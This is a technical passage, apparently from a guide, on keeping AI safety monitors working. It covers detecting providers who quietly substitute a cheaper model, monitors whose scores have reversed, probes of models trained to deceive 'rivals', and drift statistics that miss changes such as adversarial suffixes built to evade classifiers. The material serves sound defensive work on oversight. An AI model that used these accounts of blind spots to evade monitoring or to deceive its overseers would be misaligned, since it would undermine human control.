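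Real interfaces do change. The log-probability study followed 189 of them for up to several months each and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per interface per year. It found none in OpenAI's 19 interfaces. No provider confirmed a suspected change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The study of tied words followed 53 interfaces for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. For one of these, the provider had recorded in its public log that it redirected requests to an entirely different model.

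At a false-alarm rate of 5%, hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms a year. The log-probability study avoided this by reporting a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. Even a correct alarm doesn't mean the monitor has become worse, since new server software can trigger one. The natural response to an alarm is to run the labelled anchors immediately, before their next scheduled date.

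All these tests have trouble when only some requests go to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies providers who might secretly answer 10% of requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, so a fair test has to tolerate those differences. The researchers adjusted a version of Gao and colleagues' test to do so, and it then detected none of the 10% substitutions with a budget of 200 requests. A newer test from *DiFR* (2025), which checks how each answer ranks among the outputs of a trusted copy of the model, also detected none.

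API-TAIL instead measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the promised model, then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising after allowing for one overall difference in temperature. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It detected nothing in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

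This method requires a copy of the promised model's weights, so an operator can use it for an open model that a third party hosts, but not for a closed model such as Claude or GPT, where the operator has to rely on labelled canaries. If 10% of requests went to a substitute that caught nothing, a true-positive rate of 70% would fall to 63%, and the operator would need about 370 dangerous canaries to have a good chance of noticing the drop.

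## Recognising a monitor whose score has reversed

A reversed monitor does more harm than a useless one, although its scores contain more information. Negating every score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a monitor at 0.1 separates the two groups as well as a monitor at 0.9. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a protocol for comparing how well models recognise danger, therefore measures signal strength by how far AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction.

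Until somebody notices the reversal, that information makes the monitor worse than random selection at finding dangerous items. In the running example, with bell-curve scores and a threshold that gives 1% false positives, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 catches 304 of each day's 1,000 dangerous items. At an AUROC of 0.1, it catches about one every eight weeks and still produces 9,990 false flags a day. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen items a day would find about ten dangerous ones.

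### Faults in the software

A monitor's score can reverse because of a simple mismatch between the model's output and the code that reads it. A classifier may return two probabilities, one for "harmless" and one for "harmful", and a new version may list them in the opposite order. A developer may rewrite an LLM monitor's prompt to ask for a safety score instead of a suspicion score, without changing the threshold code. In both cases the log still fills with numbers in the permitted range, so the coverage checks pass.

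*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault of this kind at OpenAI. The team trained a reward model, which scores text by how much people would like it, and used the scores to train the language model GPT-2. The training signal was the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language. While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but because the penalty flipped too, the text stayed fluent. The team had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

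The reward model had evidently learned what people disliked, since training against it produced the worst text so efficiently, so a test of the reward model alone might have found nothing wrong. The operator of a monitor has to check both that a dangerous item gets a higher score than a safe one and that the system blocks the dangerous item.

Facebook's fault is less clear-cut. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on an internal report, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The News Feed was distributing posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation instead of demoting them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault dated from 2019,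 according to the internal documents, but had no noticeable effect for about two years, so a test run only when the code changed might have missed it.

Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed a software bug but said it had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, objects that the company gave no data to support this. Neither account establishes that the bug reversed demotion. If demotion normally cuts a post's views by 23%, switching it off would raise them by 30%. To tell whether demotion had reversed or only stopped, an engineer would have to compare the affected posts with similar posts that were never due for demotion. The affected posts would get more distribution than the others if demotion had reversed, and about the same if it had only stopped.

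Swapped labels in training data are harder to deal with, because the model learns from them and the damage spreads unevenly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with a reward model that preferred sound advice in all 799 of their test pairs. They trained it further on 1,000 pairs from a single field, with the labels swapped so that the harmful answer was marked as the better one. Across eight fields, the model then preferred the harmful answer in 88% of test pairs after training on medical pairs, and in 98% after training on financial pairs.

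The medical version preferred harmful advice in every pair about home safety, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships and 17% on a different set of open-ended questions. Its overall score on a standard benchmark for reward models fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, which was still better than another respected model that nobody had tampered with. An operator who relied on that benchmark would probably have approved it.

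### How a truth probe can come to rank backwards

A score can also reverse when the labels are correct and the code works. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains one way this happens, using a small game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt assigns two letters at random to stand for 0 and 1 in the answer, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

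| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those rows the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained to read the prescribed answer would get the same labels and end up with the same weights. The researcher therefore can't tell from the training data, or from testing on more conversations with allies, whether the result is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

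With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. If the probe follows the prescribed answer, it scores high when the true bit is 0 and low when it is 1, so as a truth probe it ranks cases in reverse order. Its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to give rivals a false answer in every trial. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, and the 0.006 was not a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

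Aliasing makes a reversal possible but not certain. Two other models in the study had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet in those models the probes trained on allies still ranked the truth well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. The reversal also depended on the layer. In the reversed cases that Jayabahu plots, the same kind of probe scored 1.000 at earlier layers.

The game is also much simpler than real deception. The answer is a single letter, and because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. There, the probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model in that version deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed,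 so the near-zero result comes only from the simplest form of the game.

An operator can nevertheless run into the same ambiguity. If the monitored model is cooperating in every conversation used to train the probe, the labels "this statement is true" and "this is what the model is supposed to say" always match. They differ when the model has a reason to lie, and those are the cases the operator needs the probe for.

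Jayabahu cites two earlier below-chance results for deception probes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, on data from outside the probes' training domain. The standard deviation is 0.261, so the average describes individual results poorly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.374 for one probe on one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. The same probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and reached 0.984 on one of them.

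Training the probe on prompts about dishonesty under pressure, instead of dishonesty in general, raised the 0.374 to 0.697, which suggests that the original probe was poorly matched to this kind of lie. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused either result.

### Scores that reverse in only some contexts

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found a reversal that affected only some data sources. One detector they audited adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much an image-recognition model's internal description of the image changes. It assumes that the description changes less for real photographs than for generated images. They compared 800 real images with 100 from each of seven generators.

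| Generator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.931 |
| VQDM | 0.834 |
| GLIDE | 0.822 |
| ADM | 0.816 |
| Midjourney | 0.587 |
| Wukong | 0.445 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.408 |
| All seven together | 0.692 |

Images from Stable Diffusion and Wukong, a related generator, actually changed less than photographs. Zhou and Wang ruled out a sign error partly because one formula produced every score, so a wrong sign would have reversed the scores for all seven generators. The scores also depended on the amount of noise. With a fifth as much noise, every generator scored above 0.5, and with six times as much, six of the seven were reversed and Stable Diffusion fell to 0.149. A developer could therefore reverse a working detector just by changing the amount of noise, without touching any labels or signs.

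Some scores have no reliable direction from the start. One example is a monitor built without dangerous examples, which averages the embeddings of many safe answers and scores each new answer by its similarity to that average. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) proves that safe examples alone can't guarantee that safe answers will score higher than unsafe ones. If safe answers have an average similarity of 0.6, unsafe answers might average 0.4 or 0.8, and the safe examples would look the same either way. On one of three datasets, the score was reversed with all four embedding models tested, with AUROCs between 0.358 and 0.405. On the other two, AUROCs were near chance, between 0.457 and 0.545. A score that used the difference between the average safe and average unsafe answer was above chance in every case.

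A monitor's score can reverse without any visible change in the inputs. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose AUROC dropped to 0.137 in one test period, compared with 0.483 to 0.868 in the other four. The inputs in that period looked ordinary, and a general check for input drift would not have flagged it. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome had apparently changed, and detecting that requires labelled outcomes.

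### A test with matched pairs

The most direct test for reversal uses pairs of items that differ in danger and in as little else as possible. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a piece of malware during an authorised investigation, and the other might ask for help spreading it. The operator sends both through the live monitor and checks which scores higher.

Matching matters because topic alone can produce a good score. On two full datasets of labelled answers, Kadadekar found that scores computed from the prompt alone reached AUROCs between 0.679 and 0.831. When safe and unsafe answers shared the same prompt, the prompt-only AUROC was exactly 0.5. A monitor that reacts only to alarming topics could therefore pass a test on unmatched items and fail on matched ones.

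Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used language models to write candidate pairs with a shared topic and similar phrasing but different requested actions, then reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450. For each probe he counted the pairs in the right order, the wrong order and tied:

pair accuracy = (right + ½ × tied) / all pairs

If the score is uninformative and there are no ties, each pair is like a coin toss, and the probability that all ten pairs are in the wrong order is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. Ties provide no evidence about direction. If six of the ten pairs tie and the other four are wrong, the probability is 1 in 16, which is only weak evidence of a reversal. Rounding or compressing scores can create ties, so the operator should compare the raw scores.

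The next table shows how well the test detects a reversed monitor. In it, a strongly reversed monitor puts 10% of pairs in the right order, and a mildly reversed one puts 30% in the right order.

| Pairs | Declare a reversal if this many or fewer are right | Chance if the score is uninformative | Chance if strongly reversed | Chance if mildly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1% | 74% | 15% |
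| 20 | 5 | 2.1% | 99% | 42% |
| 50 | 17 | 1.6% | over 99.9% | 78% |

Showing that something is wrong takes less evidence than showing that the ranking has reversed. A monitor that normally puts 90% of pairs in the right order would get five or fewer out of ten right less than 0.2% of the time. Such a result justifies an investigation, even though it can't distinguish a lost ranking from a reversed one. The operator can then send 20 or more fresh pairs to find out which it is.

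Existing canaries may not come in pairs. The operator can then calculate AUROC by comparing every dangerous item with every harmless one. With m dangerous items and n harmless ones, an uninformative score without ties has an average AUROC of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. It would be only 0.025 if the 400 pairwise comparisons were independent, but each example appears in 20 of them. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.40 or less about 14% of the time, so 0.40 isn't good evidence of reversal. An AUROC of 0.20 is much stronger evidence, because it is more than three standard deviations below chance. With 100 examples of each kind, the standard deviation falls to 0.041.

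A monitor can pass the pair test and still have a threshold that doesn't work. Schwarz's five main probes had pair accuracies between 0.829 and 0.929 on his main set of 70 pairs, but at thresholds chosen on other data, they flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests. The dangerous member of a pair usually scored higher, but both members were often above the threshold.

### Testing each context separately

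Combining results from different contexts can hide a reversal completely. Suppose an operator has two equally busy services, a chat application and a coding agent. In both, harmless items score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous items average +2 in the chat application and −2 in the agent, with the same spread. With ten matched pairs from each service, typical results would be:

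| Service | AUROC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 0.92 | 9 of 10 |
| Coding agent | 0.08 | 1 of 10 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 10 of 20 |

The monitor works well in the chat application but is reversed in the agent. An operator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the monitor had lost its ability to rank, and might replace it everywhere.

The combined result can even look healthy if one service supplies most of the dangerous items. If 90% of them come from the chat application, the combined AUROC is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 0.84. The monitor then appears to have become only slightly worse, though it misses almost every dangerous item in the agent. The image detector's overall AUROC of 0.692 was likewise an average of seven results, which ranged from 0.408 to 0.931.

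The inventory of paths, the categories of harm and the main languages are a good starting point for choosing contexts. Jayabahu's argument suggests also separating conversations where the monitored model has a reason to cooperate from those where it has a reason to deceive. If all the pairs come from cooperative conversations, a probe that is reversed everywhere else can still get them all right.

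As with canaries split by category, the operator has to allow for false results across many tests. Suppose there are 20 contexts with ten pairs in each, and the operator declares a reversal only when the monitor gets all ten pairs wrong. Even if the score were uninformative in every context, this rule would produce at least one false result only about 2% of the time. But it would also detect a strongly reversed context only 35% of the time. When the monitor gets at most one of the ten pairs right, it is better to test more pairs in that context before declaring a reversal.

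### Why changing the sign is rarely a safe repair

Kadadekar advises against multiplying a reversed score by −1, because the sign that works depends on the dataset and the operator can choose it only after seeing the labels. In the example with two services, changing the sign would correct the scores for the agent but reverse them for the chat application, and the combined AUROC would still be 0.50. Changing the sign of Jayabahu's ally-trained probe would similarly make it rank conversations with rivals correctly and conversations with allies backwards.

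Even in a single context, changing the sign of a reversed score may recover little of the monitor's original performance. In the bell-curve example, it raises AUROC from 0.3 to 0.7. With the threshold re-set, the monitor catches 57 dangerous items a day instead of 1, but it originally caught 700. *Testing the Test* (2026) makes a related point about anomaly detectors, which score items by how unusual they are. When anomalies resemble common normal items, many of them look more typical than the rarer normal items, and AUROC falls below 0.5. Because the cause is the overlap between the groups, changing the sign would only make the detector flag typical items.

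A sign change is the right repair when a software fault has reversed every score. To check this, the operator can re-run the fixed canaries and compare the new scores with the stored ones. If every new score is 1 minus the old one, so that 0.93 becomes 0.07 and 0.20 becomes 0.80, a software fault is almost certainly the cause. If the model has started to track something else, some scores will move a lot and others hardly at all. The operator should run this comparison on each path, because a fault in one path's software reverses only that path's scores.

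The correction belongs in the line of code that reversed the score. If somebody instead flips the sign again later in the pipeline, the monitor will work until another engineer fixes the original error, which will reverse the score again.

### Refitting on both kinds of context

When the score tracks the wrong thing, it is better to retrain the monitor on examples where the competing explanations disagree. In Jayabahu's game, that means including conversations with rivals, labelled with the true bit. In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the old and retrained probes' directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas a reversed copy of the old probe would have a similarity of −1.

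The perfect score after refitting shows that the true bit was still linearly recoverable from the activations. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also trained on about 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal numbers of examples. It also doesn't mean that the probe will work in a third context. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both contexts of the simple game, unchanged, to the version where the model has to work out the bit, AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

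Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour the operator is trying to catch, and the operator may have none from a model that hasn't been caught yet. For ordinary harmful content, a modest number may be enough. Kadadekar recovered most of the benefit of full labelling with between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers. Unlabelled answers worked poorly when only 5% were unsafe, with AUROCs between 0.460 and 0.563, and the unsafe share of live traffic is usually far lower.

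Retraining can introduce a reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each wording. The new probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once on another wording and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged one both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. An operator who retrains a probe after a model update should keep the old probe running alongside the new one and compare them on pairs from deceptive conversations before switching.

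## Watching for drift in inputs and scores

Drift statistics measure how far the inputs or scores in current live traffic differ from a reference sample. They need no labels and, unlike canaries and matched pairs, don't require anyone to choose test items. They are good at detecting faults that change the scores of most items, such as a formatting error that lowers every score, but very bad at detecting a failure that affects only dangerous items, because these make up so little of the traffic.

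### The procedure

1. Choose a reference window from a period when the monitor had recently passed its canary tests. With a fixed reference, slow changes add up until they become visible, but the reference eventually goes out of date. A rolling reference, such as the previous four weeks, keeps up with ordinary change but also absorbs a slow decline in the monitor. An operator can keep both.

2. Choose what to watch on each path. The flag rate, the distribution of scores and the share of invalid replies are already in the log. Embeddings of the text take more computation, but they can reveal a new kind of input that hasn't changed the scores.

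3. Compare each new window, such as an hour or 10,000 items, with the reference, using one of the statistics below.

4. Set the alarm level by replaying ordinary traffic. Leong ran the whole detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest value that the statistic reached in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those maxima. With only 50 streams, that percentile depends mostly on the top two, so an operator should use more.

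The reference sample should be large. In one of Leong's experiments, rephrased harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. A detector with 100 reference scores flagged the change in 4 of 10 streams, and one with 500 flagged it in all 10.

The replayed traffic should also stay in its original order, because shuffling hides the drift that is always present in real traffic. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), alarm levels set on shuffled data caused false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on the same data in its real order. Levels set on the ordered data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the real faults.

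Scores are a sensible default to watch for drift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of summarising images before testing them for drift. Overall, the output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier worked best, ahead of the raw images and several kinds of compression.

### Three drift statistics

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

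D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

where F(s) is the share of items that score s or less. If 60% of reference items score 0.1 or less but only 45% of new items do, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, D is 0.15. With n reference items and m new ones, chance pushes D above about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) in 5% of tests.

If every score falls by one standard deviation, the KS statistic D is about 0.38, and a window of 100 items is plenty to detect the change. But the KS test is weak at the ends of the distribution, where a monitor's threshold usually lies. If the share of items above the threshold doubles from 1% to 2% and little else changes, D is only about 0.01. Detecting that change takes about 18,500 items with the KS test, even with a very large reference sample, but about 400 by counting flags. The KS test can also raise an alarm when no verdict has changed, as it often did after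 model updates.

The *population stability index (PSI)* comes from credit scoring. The operator divides the scores into B bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the shares of reference items and new items in bin i. PSI can't detect a change within a bin, so the monitor's threshold should be a boundary between two bins. It is also undefined if a bin is empty.

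Users of PSI often apply a fixed cut-off. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the rule that a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change, but warns that the right cut-off depends on the sample size and the number of bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of PSI when nothing has changed. It is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is

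(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a large reference sample and 50 new items, PSI averages about 0.18 by chance. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift, using a cut-off of 0.2. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 items a day, on 29 with 100 and on fewer than two with 200. But with a million items in each window, chance produces a PSI of only about 0.00002, and a cut-off of 0.2 would miss almost any real change.

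*Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)* can compare whole embeddings, not just single numbers. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two items. The usual choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for items much further apart than σ. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Gao and colleagues' test for changed model interfaces does the same calculation, using the number of matching tokens as the kernel. As in that test, randomly splitting the pooled items shows how large a value to expect by chance.

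MMD can detect new topics or writing styles even when the scores look the same, but σ has to suit the change. Singh shifted one of 14 features in a table of census data, and MMD with default settings detected almost none of the shifts. The calculation also compares every pair of items, so the operator has to sample from a busy stream.

### Testing every hour

An operator who tests four quantities on ten paths every hour runs 960 tests a day. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator should expect nearly ten false alarms a day. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) reduces the number of false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. It also requires the operator to decide in advance how many tests to run, but monitoring has no planned end.

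Sequential tests solve this problem by treating evidence as money. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler has no way to make money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that something has changed. If W is the gambler's wealth, a result known as Ville's inequality gives

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

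An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often anyone checks.

For example, suppose a monitor normally catches 70% of dangerous canaries, and the operator wants to know if that rate has halved. Each catch multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.70 = 0.5, and each miss multiplies it by 0.65/0.30 ≈ 2.17. If the monitor still works, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.17 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate has fallen to 35%, the wealth reaches 100 after about 20 fresh canaries on average.

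The gambler's wealth shrinks while the monitor works, typically to about one hundred-billionth of its starting value after 100 canaries. If the monitor then fails, the alarm will take about 115 canaries to go off instead of 20. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* fixes this by starting a new bet with each canary and adding up the wealth from all the bets. If the alarm goes off when the sum reaches c, false alarms are at least c canaries apart on average. With 20 canaries a day and c = 7,300, false alarms would average at least a year apart, and the test would still detect the halved rate in about two days.

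The same method works on unlabelled scores. Leong tested a version that multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(s − μ₀) for each new score s, where μ₀ is the normal average score and λ is a stake chosen before seeing s. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if μ₀ is right. In simulations with that limit set at 5%, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when μ₀ was known exactly, up to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores, and up to 2.2% when it was estimated from 2,000.

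The betting test was slower than the KS detector when Leong gave both the same 500 reference scores. It took 35.7 items on average to detect an abrupt change, compared with 27.5 for KS. Another version of the betting test, which keeps 50 overlapping bets running, had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% without separate tuning for each classifier. But when shifted items built up to 20% of the stream for the classifier Llama Guard, this version detected the change in only 13% of runs, compared with 97% for KS.

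### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested the KS detector on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. With 20 random orders and two window sizes, this gave 800 combinations, or cells. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm.

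By this standard, the detector succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. With a window of 100 items, the alarm came on average 39.7 items after the shift. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream. The next table shows the average delay, in items, for successful detections across both window sizes.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
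|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased requests | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

No classifier was fastest for every shift, so an operator with several monitors should set and test the alarm separately for each.

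Leong warns that these results measure how well the method detects a change in the score distribution, not a loss of accuracy. All the reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give the shifted prompts much higher scores and set off the alarm. The test is also far easier than real monitoring, because the traffic changes from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point.

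Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation where a constant share of items was shifted, the KS detector needed that share to be 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the normal score instead of looking at one window at a time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 items to detect the change. Dangerous items make up 0.1% of traffic in the running example, far below both shares.

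Leong also tested DeBERTa on a more realistic mixture of harmless traffic that included ordinary chat, code, creative writing and long conversations. The KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because its alarm threshold had been set on a more uniform set of prompts. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic may be harder still, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

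### When only the dangerous items change

With a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor in that example has an overall flag rate of

0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.069%

If the true-positive rate halves to 35%, the flag rate becomes

0.001 × 0.35 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.034%

The monitor now misses half of what it used to catch, but the flag rate has moved by only 0.035 percentage points. The standard error of a flag rate measured on n items is √(0.01069 × 0.98931 / n). For the change to equal three standard errors, n must be about 777,000.

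An operator with a million items a day collects that many in 19 hours, and one with 10,000 a day needs 11 weeks. Both figures assume the operator knows the normal flag rate exactly and nothing else changes. If the normal rate comes from a reference sample of the same size, each sample has to be twice as large. A sequential test doesn't help much. Even a gambler who knew the exact size of the change would need about 790,000 items on average to multiply their stake by 100, compared with about 20 canaries for the same failure.

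The assumption that nothing else changes is the bigger problem. The halved true-positive rate removes 350 flags a day. If the number of false flags normally varies by 5% from day to day, its standard deviation is about 500 flags. The operator would have to average about 19 days to detect the drop, even if each day's variation were independent. The operator still wouldn't know why the flag rate fell, because half as many dangerous items, or a false-positive rate of 0.965% instead of 1%, would produce almost exactly the same number of flags.

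Comparing whole score distributions doesn't avoid this limit. If the scores of harmless items stay the same, the KS statistic can't exceed the base rate, here 0.001, because only that share of the items has moved. When the true-positive rate halves in the bell-curve example, the KS statistic is about 0.00035, and the test would need about 15 million items to detect the change. A two-bin PSI of flagged and unflagged items would be about 0.000012, far below the 0.25 threshold. MMD is affected even more, because MMD² shrinks with the square of the share of items that change.

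An operator is more likely to detect the failure by monitoring where dangerous items are concentrated. Suppose all 1,000 of them arrive on one path that gets 20,000 requests a day, a base rate of 5%. The same failure then lowers that path's flag rate from 4.45% to 2.70%, which is detectable after about 1,250 requests. In a cascade with an accurate second stage, the share of first-stage flags that the second stage confirms falls from 6.5% to 3.4%, which is detectable after about 550 flags. However, a drop in dangerous traffic could look the same in either check.

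### A reversal that leaves the scores unchanged

A monitor's ranking can reverse completely without changing the overall distribution of scores. The table shows two days of a million items each. The monitor gives only four different scores and flags items at 0.9.

| Score | Dangerous, day 1 | Harmless, day 1 | Dangerous, day 2 | Harmless, day 2 | All items, either day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 9,990 | 0 | 10,690 | 10,690 |
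| 0.5 | 300 | 99,700 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 789,310 | 300 | 789,010 | 789,310 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100,000 | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

The monitor catches 700 dangerous items on the first day, with an AUROC of 0.98, and none on the second, with an AUROC of 0.18. But the last column is the same on both days, so the flag rate is unchanged, and KS, PSI and the MMD of the scores are all exactly zero. No sample size or alarm level would allow these measures to detect the failure.

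Only 1,000 of the 999,000 harmless items had to score higher to offset the dangerous ones that now score lower. This could happen if attackers adopted a disguise that gets low scores in the same week that a poisoning case in the news prompted innocent questions with alarming words. An exact match would be very unlikely, but the two changes only have to cancel closely enough that the difference falls within normal variation.

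Embeddings might reveal the new disguise or topic if enough items changed. They can't reveal a change in the monitor or the policy if the texts stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states more generally that, without labels, a detector can find a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers only if the inputs change too. When the monitor has changed, re-scoring fixed canaries reveals the problem immediately.

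Rabanser and colleagues recognised that inputs can shift while a compressed version of them stays the same, and a monitor's score is an extremely compressed version of a text. They thought this would be very unlikely unless somebody caused it deliberately, and they did not offer their method as a defence against attackers, which AI monitors do face. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. Most scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, and the KS detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, partly because there were so few prompts.

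### Harmless changes that set off the alarm

Drift statistics also react to harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their method detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The method also raised an alarm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set.

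The methods in the same study often missed small changes that could matter more. Across the simulated shifts, when a change affected 10% of the images, the best method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison on 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN*. They counted a shift as benign unless it lowered the model's accuracy by about 4.8 percentage points or more. MMD detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm on almost every batch in five of the seven benign datasets. In one of those five, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

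They also explain why no statistic based only on the inputs can avoid this. A change in traffic affects accuracy only to the extent that it moves items into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. A drift statistic responds to movement anywhere, and without labels the operator doesn't know where that region is. (The next section covers methods that try to estimate it.)

A simple response is to tolerate some change, and *USAD* (2026) recommends testing only whether a difference exceeds an accepted range. In its image experiments, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmlessly shifted batches detected over 99% of batches that an attacker had altered. This works when the attack changes the data more than ordinary drift does. In the running example, any range wide enough to allow for 500 extra or missing false flags would also hide the loss of 350 catches.

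Another response to an alarm is to label a few of the most unusual items. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old items from new ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on the items that looked most distinctively new. This approximated the model's accuracy on the new data while requiring labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the items. A monitor's reviewers could read the 100 prompts that look least like the reference sample. This would reveal a new kind of attack only if it looked different from ordinary traffic.

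### Allowing for a change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the betting approach with an adjustment for harmless drift. It runs two sequential tests. The main test measures how far the model's predictions were from the correct answers. The other uses only the inputs and detects new kinds of item.

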